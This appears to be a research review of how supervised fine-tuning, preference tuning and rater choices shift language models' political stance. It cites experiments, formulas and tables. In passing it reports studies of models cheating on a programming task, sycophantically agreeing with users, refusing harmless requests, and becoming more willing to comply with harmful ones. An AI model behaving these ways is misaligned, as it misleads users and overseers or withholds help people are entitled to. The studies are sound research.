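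On immigration, the smaller Llama model became much more neutral when trained on WildChat, with a drift magnitude of +0.38 for neutral answers and a drift time of 0.09. When it was trained on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. Each version therefore moved towards the most common stance in its training examples, which were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. Qwen 3 followed the same pattern, so in this experiment the outcome depended far more on the dataset than on the base model.

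The change may have come even earlier than the drift time of 0.09 suggests. Bhatia and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, and 0.09 roughly corresponds to the first copy, saved after about 64,000 of WildChat's examples.

Some of the drift could come from the model learning to answer questions, since GPT-4o may class a base model's rambling as neutral. This would affect the size of the changes, but it can't explain why two copies of the same base model ended up with different stances. WildChat has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca, which could explain part of that difference.

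Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they attribute to the GPT-3.5 model that wrote the answers. The other 38% were balanced discussions. Learning to decline the question "Should we stop immigration?" does not teach a model how to summarise a debate on it. Alpaca's lean towards support may reflect agreeableness more than ideology. The topics include the death penalty as well as abortion and immigration, so a model that supported all of them would belong to no political camp.

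Fine-tuning can teach a model an ideology when that is the aim. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to discard unsuitable posts and write an instruction for each remaining post to answer. About 9,000 right-leaning examples moved Llama 3 8B to the right on the Political Compass Test, and about 11,000 left-leaning ones moved it to the left. The training used a single graphics card and changed only a small fraction of the model's parameters.

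Training without the instructions shifted the model's stated opinions less. This suggests that slanted text affects those opinions more when the model is trained to produce it as an answer than when it is trained on it as plain text, as in pretraining. The evidence is weak, because the comparison rests on one chart that gives no numbers.

The steering also made answers less coherent. When a left-tuned version of Mistral was asked about its ideology, its answer described it as a libertarian and trailed off into "can't afford it". Agiza and colleagues got more coherent answers through preference tuning on pairs of good and bad replies written by Llama 3 70B.

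PoliTune shows that fine-tuning can shift a model's stance, but it used data chosen for its slant. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of what ordinary examples usually do.

### Larger models and other traits

These experiments all used small models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested much larger ones. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models were similar in how often they refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones or cheated on a programming task.

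This suggests that the later stages added little to these behaviours, but it doesn't show whether they came from pretraining or SFT, because every model compared had gone through both. The tests didn't cover political stance, and the team warns against applying the result to other model families.

A trait doesn't always come from examples that visibly display it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reports that removing examples with an unwanted property from the SFT data often works "surprisingly poorly". If political slant behaves the same way, deleting openly partisan answers from the SFT data may not make the model neutral.

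Some traits do arise after SFT. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured how strongly Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct preferred harmless options at each training stage. The preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then jumped at preference tuning. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which writes out its reasoning and went through the same stages, the preference stayed near the base level throughout. Preference tuning used rankings of chat answers for the Instruct model and rankings of reasoning quality for the Think model, so the content of the data probably mattered more than the stage.

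In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the overall stereotype score of OLMo 2 1B changed little after SFT. It was 0.591 after SFT and 0.599 after preference tuning, and it stayed close to that during reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in topic explain part of the disagreement. Almost any example answer about immigration displays a stance, even if the stance is a refusal, so SFT gives the model a stance to copy. Few example answers display anchoring, so a model's tendency to anchor is more likely to come from its base model. The source of preferences between countries is harder to identify. General instruction data probably contains few examples about disputes between governments, but a company could teach a preference with a small number of careful answers about its own country.

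How the models are tested probably accounts for more. A direct question tests how a model has learned to respond, which post-training directly changes. Lerner and Yvon's measure tests which words the model predicts, which it learned mostly in pretraining. They also cite Labat and colleagues, who found that surveys can't assess base models because the answers vary too much with the wording. A survey that finds no slant in a base model is therefore weak evidence that the slant came later.

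A neutral task uses both kinds of learning. When a model summarises the debate on work visas, it chooses between "crackdown" and "tighter rules" as likely next words, so pretraining may strongly influence the choice. Whether the summary covers rents as well as hospitals may depend more on the example summaries in SFT. This division is a conjecture, as nobody has yet measured drift in the same model's summaries before and after SFT. The base model could do the task with a few worked examples in the prompt.

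Model size explains the least of the disagreement between studies. Bladon and Bent, Itzhak and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues all used models of 3 to 11 billion parameters and still reached different conclusions. But size may affect how strong the slant is. In Haller and colleagues' questionnaire, post-training raised the average bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 12.8 to 28.7 percentage points, but that of the 70B model only from 9.2 to 9.4. The 70B model's bias still shifted by about 15 points per statement, but the shifts went in both directions, so the average barely changed. The 405B chat model had an average bias of only 5.0 points. Larger models are also better at predicting a person's answer from the 60 examples, which lowers their bias score on this test regardless of what they would say without the examples.

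## When does preference tuning move a model's stance?

Preference tuning moves a model's stance when the chosen answers differ in stance from the rejected ones and the training settings let the model change a lot from its starting point. Ordinary preference data has little contrast in stance, but it still made one small model noticeably less neutral. The evidence comes from answers to opinion questions and from the scores that reward models give to short texts. No study appears to have measured how preference tuning changes the stance drift in a model's summaries or edits.

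### Reward minus a penalty

Most methods of preference tuning start from the same objective. The developer wants answers that earn a high reward, but also wants the model to stay close to where it started, because a model trained on reward alone tends to find strange answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is therefore

average reward − beta × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. If the probabilities haven't changed, the KL is zero. Beta is the penalty for each unit of KL.

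This trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model summarising the debate on a work visa bill calls the bill a "crackdown" in half its summaries and "tighter rules" in the other half, and the "crackdown" summaries receive 0.1 more reward. With beta at 0.1, preference tuning multiplies the odds of a "crackdown" summary by exp(1), or about 2.72, which raises its share to 73%. With beta at 1, the factor is only exp(0.1), or about 1.105, and the share rises to 52.5%.

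The penalty explains why the share stops at 73% when beta is 0.1. Moving from 50% to 73% raises the average reward by 0.023 and the penalty by 0.011. Moving from 50% to 100% would raise the average reward by 0.050 but the penalty by 0.069.

The starting probability matters as much as the reward. If only 1% of the summaries had said "crackdown" at the start, the same reward and the lower beta would raise that to 2.7%. If both kinds of summary received the same reward, their shares wouldn't change, so preference tuning that rewards both stances equally preserves any slant left by SFT.

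Papers define beta differently. In the more common notation, used in the formulas above, a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point. Christian and colleagues instead multiply the reward by beta, so a larger beta means more movement. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of the usual coefficient, so that a larger value also means more movement.

### PPO, DPO and SimPO

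Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the objective directly. The language model writes answers to a set of requests, and a reward model scores them. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from these scores, then updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training, so a stance the model almost never takes is unlikely to become common.

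Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward that would have produced any given model, which is beta × log(new probability / starting probability) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a request. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The developer can therefore train directly on pairs, by minimising

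−log σ(beta × (C − R)),

where C is log(new probability / starting probability) for the chosen answer, R is the same quantity for the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which uses DPO to train models to write consensus statements, notes that the starting model stays frozen throughout. Every comparison is thus still anchored to it.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the starting model from the training objective. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, multiplied by beta, and pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's by a set margin, gamma. Small updates keep the new model near the starting model, but the objective doesn't penalise moving away.

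### What beta does in DPO

Suppose raters prefer one stance to another in 60% of comparisons, and the model starts out taking each stance half the time. DPO trained to completion makes beta × (the change in log-odds) equal to log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With beta at 1, the model ends up taking the preferred stance 60% of the time, matching the raters. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the change in log-odds is ten times as large, and the model takes that stance 98% of the time.

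Raising beta in DPO normally helps preserve a neutral stance because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues write the opposite, that a smaller beta produces less drift. This reverses the formula and conflicts with their own description of PPO, where a large beta holds the model in place. Beta also scales each DPO update, so a short run with a small beta could in principle move the model less. But common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel that scaling, and slower learning doesn't strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

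### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues tested ordinary preference data on the smaller Llama 3 model after SFT on WildChat, which had made its answers largely neutral. They used UltraFeedback, which contains 60,908 pairs of model-written answers ranked by ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The table shows how the average probability of each stance changed. On climate change, "support" means support for action.

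| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
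| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

SimPO turned about a quarter of the model's answers on climate change from neutral to supportive, and it raised support for immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. The paper calls the shifts from preference tuning minimal, which is fair for PPO on abortion but not for SimPO on climate change. SFT had the larger effect overall in these experiments, but preference tuning still matters to developers who care about neutrality.

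Neutral answers became less common in all nine rows, though the rows come from only three training runs and so aren't nine independent results. The stance didn't always shift in the same direction. With support scored as +1 and opposition as −1, the stance on climate change moved by +0.21 under PPO and +0.30 under SimPO, but by −0.09 under DPO. All three methods used the same preference pairs, so the preference data alone can't explain the direction of the shift.

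A likely reason for the loss of neutrality is that helpfulness ratings penalise refusals. Most of the neutral WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues checked were refusals, and a rater looking for a helpful answer will usually prefer one that engages with the question. A model that does engage with a question about climate change will often support action, because much of its training text and most of the evidence point that way. If so, the model has become more willing to answer, but its leaning may not have changed. Counting refusals separately from balanced discussions would test this explanation. The distinction matters for neutral tasks because a model seldom refuses to summarise an article, so tuning has fewer refusals to remove.

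Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For each pair, they estimated the probabilities that each answer would support, oppose or stay neutral, and calculated the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The distance was close to zero for most pairs in UltraFeedback and most in HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness that also produced little change on abortion. The two answers often took the same position but differed in style or tone.

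Like the stance distance used for summaries, this measure ignores direction. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a dataset have no gap. If the chosen answers in the other 10% lean left half the time and right half the time, their effects should roughly cancel. If they all lean left, training steadily pushes the model left, even though the distances are the same in both cases. An audit of preference data for drift should therefore report the average signed difference on each issue as well as the distance.

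### A deliberately large value gap

To test a larger gap, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics and had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained models once with the supporting answers labeled as chosen and once with the labels swapped. The table shows the change in the rewarded stance, again for the smaller Llama 3 model after SFT on WildChat.

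| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate change, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The DPO results show that preference tuning can override the stance that SFT set. After SFT, the model listed arguments on both sides when asked whether abortion should be legal and free in all circumstances. After DPO with supportive answers as the chosen ones, it stated that it supported the right to abortion. When trained with PPO on the same pairs instead, it still listed both sides.

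Bhatia and colleagues' full results don't bear out their conclusion that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but only partly instils one it doesn't. Averaged over the 11 topics, the rewarded stance rose by 0.42 when it was support and by 0.49 when it was opposition, and opposition gained more on six topics. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have become the dominant stance. Their explanation, that the training signal is strongest where the model already favours the chosen answer, doesn't follow from the DPO formula, which gives every pair the same weight at the first step because every probability still equals its starting value.

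The differences between methods are also hard to interpret. The paper credits PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but the PPO runs used a coefficient of 0.05 and the DPO runs a beta of 0.1. If the rewards were on a similar scale, PPO was less constrained from moving away from its starting model. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. That could account for much of DPO's larger effect. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each method until all three fitted the preference data about equally well.

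PPO sometimes changes the starting stance. In results for models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, PPO with opposing answers marked as preferred raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to climate action by 0.42. DPO raised them by 0.26 and 0.11. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for two Alpaca-trained models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so at least one of those sets must be an error. Unless both sets are wrong, PPO moved one model a long way. The Alpaca-trained model may have taken sides more often than the WildChat-trained model, which may have written too few opposing answers for PPO to reinforce.

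It is also less clear how the value gap matters for PPO and SimPO than for DPO. With supportive answers rewarded, PPO moved the WildChat-trained model less on all three topics than UltraFeedback had, and SimPO moved it less on immigration and climate change. These results don't rule out that a wide gap strengthens the signal, because UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs and so gave the model more than six times as many updates. A cleaner test would use the same number of pairs and the same prompts, and vary only how far apart the two answers are.

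*Digital Pantheon* (2026), a simulation of coalition talks between political parties, applies the same principle on purpose. It argues that SFT on party manifestos leaves a model's habit of encyclopedic neutrality intact, so it adds a round of DPO in which neutral answers are among the rejected ones. This is a design choice, not a measured result, but a developer could unintentionally remove neutrality in much the same way if raters regularly reject careful, two-sided answers as dull or evasive.

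Some of Bhatia and colleagues' prompts were close to neutral tasks, such as a question about what the major debates over reproductive rights in the United States are. The supportive answer described the debate from the viewpoint of "pro-choice advocates, like myself", and the opposing answer emphasized the view that life begins at conception. Training on such pairs could plausibly slant a model's explanations of disputes, but the researchers tested only its answers to questions that invite a position.

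### Balanced pairs can preserve a slant

The formula predicts that giving both sides equal space in the preference data won't make a slanted model neutral. If each side wins half the comparisons, both get the same reward, and the best solution is the starting model with its slant unchanged.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and rewrote some of them 25 ways each. They built training sets in which the Democratic answer appeared from 0% to 100% of the time. With SFT alone, they produced eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then tried to bring each one back to 50%.

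A second round of SFT on a mix between 40% and 60% Democratic succeeded with all eleven models. DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started. Bringing an extreme model back to 50% took a clear majority of answers from the other side. By the formula's rough estimate, if a model takes one stance 99% of the time, the other stance must win 61% of comparisons to bring it back to 50% with beta at 0.1, and 99% with beta at 1.

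Some training sequences included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and compares their rewards. For some starting models, no mix of data in these sequences brought the model back to 50%. The researchers point out that GRPO gives a model little to learn from when nearly all the sampled answers are the same. PPO has a similar weakness with stances the model rarely takes.

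The models also amplified imbalances in their training data. When 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the models gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. This happened with both SFT and DPO, so the DPO formula can't be the whole explanation. Training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least, and letting the models reason before answering brought their answers close to the proportions in the data. On questions the training didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority side, but less.

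These were multiple-choice answers, which suit such training unusually well because each stance is a single option. A summary can lean in several ways at once, so a developer would have to balance all of them to build a balanced dataset.

### Evidence from full training runs

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) first reported that more training on human feedback made models express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. Those models are now very old, and no one appears to have repeated the test at each training stage of a current model.

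The closest recent work uses another test from the same paper. In this test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave this test to three open models after each stage of training.

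| Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is not the main cause of sycophancy, partly because the models after SFT already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference tuning. That ratio overstates the effect of SFT, since the base model of Olmo 3 already had 88%. The increases in score are more informative. Preference tuning contributed none of the increase in SmolLM3, about a tenth in Olmo 3 and a third in Tülu 3. More than half of the increase in Olmo 3 came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. These figures still support the conclusion for these models, but it concerns agreement with users. A model that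 agrees with everyone has no political direction of its own, so the results neither confirm nor refute the claim about stronger political views.

Studies of Olmo 3's values found a larger role for preference tuning than Bhatia and colleagues did. *Where do LLM values come from*, which ranks the model's values after each training stage, found the largest changes during SFT and DPO. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO without training the model, by comparing its internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. This supports the idea that the contrast within preference pairs drives the change, and suggests developers could check for a political value gap before training.

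A small part of a preference dataset can change a model's behaviour even if the average value gap is small. Preference tuning had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one did not (Ai2, 2026). That behaviour was not political, but a few hundred pairs about immigration could presumably have a similar effect on answers about immigration while barely changing the dataset's average. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's preference data takes a clearer stance on law and order than its pretraining or SFT data, although their figures don't measure the value gap.

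### How a reward model acquires a slant

A reward model can learn a slant from its training comparisons if the chosen answers lean one way. It can also learn one from data with almost no political content. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) reported an early example of this, using models that are now dated.

Researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic, and scored them with reward models. Three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained three sizes of Pythia as reward models that prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts: everyday facts, science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The left-leaning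 statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, and the larger models usually had the larger gap.

Political content in the training facts is an unlikely cause. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of the misconceptions set and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found before training. They also tested whether style could explain the slant. For instance, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, a reward model might learn to give negations lower scores. They trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the slant for the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not for the other three sets. Short phrases therefore explain at most part of the result, although this model would miss subtler differences in tone.

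Even if left-leaning statements are more often true, that doesn't explain the whole pattern. It could explain the slant on climate change, where the evidence favours one side. It works less well for labour unions, where the truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements most strongly, because the value of unions isn't a matter of fact. These models also preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty, and the justice of executions isn't a matter of fact either.

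The test statements may be slanted. If GPT-3.5 wrote more careful or more plausible arguments for the left, a reward model that had learned to recognise reliable-sounding text would score them higher, whatever its own political leaning. Fulay and colleagues checked the pairs for quality but acknowledge that statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them. Statements written by committed supporters of each side would be a better test.

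Pretraining is the remaining possible cause. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which has about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A base model could learn from such text that left-leaning claims tend to appear alongside factual writing, and training it to reward facts might then lead it to reward those claims too. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. Finding it would require taking base models with different pretraining data and training them as reward models on the same facts.

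Christian and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for other values. Besides the one-word test for "the greatest thing ever" that separated "Freedom" from "Love", they trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. They then used these models to score words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama version ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma version did, and the relationship words lower.

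With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap, and even that many weren't enough in a further comparison with reward models built on Qwen. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

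Both new reward models were built from models that had already been post-trained, so that earlier post-training could have contributed to the gap. But the researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the versions that had only been pretrained, which makes pretraining the more likely origin. They didn't test political statements, and a preference for "success" over "friends" isn't clearly left-wing or right-wing.

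If political slant behaves the same way, the base model affects the result of preference tuning in two ways, as the starting point and through the reward. Suppose a model calls the visa bill a "crackdown" in 60% of its summaries. An even-handed reward model would leave that share unchanged. A reward model built on the same base might also favor the word and score those summaries 0.1 higher. With beta at 0.1, the share would then rise to 80%, even if the human raters had no preference about the word.

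## Does it matter who rates the answers?

Groups of raters judge the same answers somewhat differently. The evidence for this is good, although people within a group also disagree a lot. Models trained on one group's ratings also differ a little from models trained on another's, but the evidence comes from only two studies of small models, and neither measured political stance in what a model writes. Raters' politics may also shift the stance of summaries and edits, but this is conjecture because none of these studies used a neutral task.

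### Different ratings for the same answers

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety filters wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

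The table shows the statistically significant gaps. The last column converts each odds ratio into the first group's chance of rating an answer above a given point on the scale, assuming the comparison group's chance is 50%.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
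| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Conservatives rated the answers higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, with a 27.1% difference in odds. The abstract gives this figure as 27.9%, which is the difference in odds for sensitivity. In the example above, the gap is about six percentage points. The emotional awareness result is also one of 70 comparisons, of which three or four would look significant by chance, and its p-value of 0.01 leaves some doubt.

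Liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly on the other three qualities, including helpfulness, where the odds ratio was 1.00. Helpfulness is the quality most often rated in general preference datasets, so raters' politics may matter less there than the headline gaps suggest.

Partisan gaps also appear in ratings of political comments. For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent each label 3,750 YouTube comments on American news videos as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Democrats and independents agreed at 0.477, Democrats and Republicans at 0.408, and Republicans and independents at 0.396. Each comment had only one rater from each party, so the study can't measure how often raters from the same party would have agreed.

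Some of the disagreement may arise because raters interpret the same comment differently. One commenter thanked somebody for a story that showed "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Republican rater labeled the comment negative, and the other two labeled it positive. "Treatment" could refer to how society treats trans people or to their medical care, and the label depends on which meaning the rater assumed.

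*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences. The researchers asked 550 people what someone should do in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should hide that fear from the team. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and the rate was 42% in both England and the United States. The largest gap between age groups was six percentage points.

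These results conflict with those of Ali and colleagues less than they seem to. Men and women gave almost identical ratings for emotional awareness in that study too, and Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any quality. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't report results by political affiliation, the comparison that matters most here. Two groups with the same average in their study could also differ, by choosing the empathetic action equally often but in different dilemmas.

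### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o mini marked each of the trained models' answers as emotionally aware or not and rated its toxicity from 0 to 1.

When results were pooled across the seven models, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). That is about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

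The political gap is fairly large compared with the 0.083 gain in emotional awareness from training on everybody's ratings of it. The gap between men and women is minor compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everybody's toxicity ratings.

Conservatives gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings showed more of it. These findings don't conflict, because DPO trains a model only on the contrast between two answers. A group that gives every answer an extra half point raises its average rating without changing which answers it ranks above others, so the training signal stays the same.

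The judge model may also have contributed to the gap. When Pofcher and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label their comments, it matched the Democrats' labels 59.6% of the time and the Republicans' 55.2%. If its ratings of emotional awareness are also closer to those liberals would give, it would score liberal-trained models higher than a conservative judge would. Ali and colleagues had two human experts check the scores on 50 answers. The experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time, but Ali and colleagues don't report the experts' politics.

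The liberal and conservative copies trained on ratings of emotional awareness differed in that trait but not significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50). Training on everybody's ratings of one trait did affect the other, though. Toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and emotional awareness ratings cut toxicity by about 0.15. So preference tuning can change a quality that nobody rated, and political stance could be one, although Ali and colleagues didn't measure it.

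Pofcher and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 3 8B to label comments, each on one political group's labels, and ran them on 150,000 new comments. Agreement between the Democratic and independent copies was 0.670, while the Republican copy's agreement with each of them was about 0.57. The copies therefore reproduced the partisan pattern among the raters. They were classifiers, which output labels and don't generate text. A developer who used one to select training examples would be applying that group's view of what counts as hostile, but Pofcher and colleagues didn't test this.

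### What happens to disagreement

Raters seldom agree, even within a group. In Ali and colleagues' data, about three people rated each answer, and in 85.3% of cases they didn't all give the same rating. Developers usually settle such splits by majority vote, which can make a divided pool look unanimous.

Suppose ten raters compare two summaries of the debate on work visas, one that says "crackdown" and one that says "tighter rules". Six prefer "tighter rules" and four prefer "crackdown", and the same split recurs in 100 such pairs. If the developer keeps every vote, the training data contains 600 comparisons in favour of "tighter rules" and 400 against. With majority voting, it contains 100 in favour and none against, so DPO will push the model towards "tighter rules" for as long as training lasts.

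Smaller panels weaken the effect. If three raters drawn at random from the same pool judge each pair, "tighter rules" wins the majority vote on about 65% of pairs, and with five raters it wins on about 68%. Keeping every vote doesn't guarantee a model that splits 60/40 either, because DPO with a low beta exaggerates the split.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, using the toxicity ratings.

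| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from as a majority vote did. This explains at most part of its advantage, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well. An average partly reflects a lone objection. If three people rate an answer 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. With three raters and five options, there is often no majority. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. The unanimous set contained only about 15% of the answers.

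Detail in the ratings helped too. A five-point scale cut toxicity by 0.242, and a simple yes or no cut it by 0.198.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, not just noise. This is convincing for toxicity, since nearly everyone wants less of it. People don't agree on which way a model's answers on immigration should move, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping every rating makes a model more neutral. Keeping every rating would at least keep the minority's preferences in the data.

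Finished models tend to take one side on questions that divide people. Taubenfeld and colleagues told 25 models to recommend a single action for each of their dilemmas. Even where people split evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Models from different developers agreed at least 83% of the time, so switching chatbots would seldom give a different answer. Majority voting could produce this pattern, but so could several other training steps, and the study didn't vary any of them.

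### A bias that all the raters share

Keeping every vote preserves disagreement, but it doesn't help if the raters all lean the same way. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters. They signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and gave the raters a bias towards certain names. Given two equally good answers, a rater with the average bias would choose the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The model used both kinds of name equally often before DPO, but afterwards it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96.

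Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't reveal such a bias. Comparing raters shows how much more biased one is than another. But if every rater slightly prefers summaries of the visa debate that end with the hospitals, the votes look exactly as they would if those summaries were better. A politically mixed pool makes a shared bias less likely and shows where raters differ, but it doesn't show what counts as neutral.

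Their correction adds a term for each rater's bias towards a feature that the developer names in advance. It removed 81–95% of the shift. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the lengthening. The developer still has to choose how often the finished model should show the feature. For stance, this means choosing one of the competing definitions of neutrality.

### Whose opinions tuned models resemble

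The idea that models take on their raters' politics owes much to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.773 for conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 for conservatives and 0.721 for liberals, so it matched both groups less closely, and the drop was larger for conservatives. Its scores were lower partly because it usually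 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any group of Democrats would give him.

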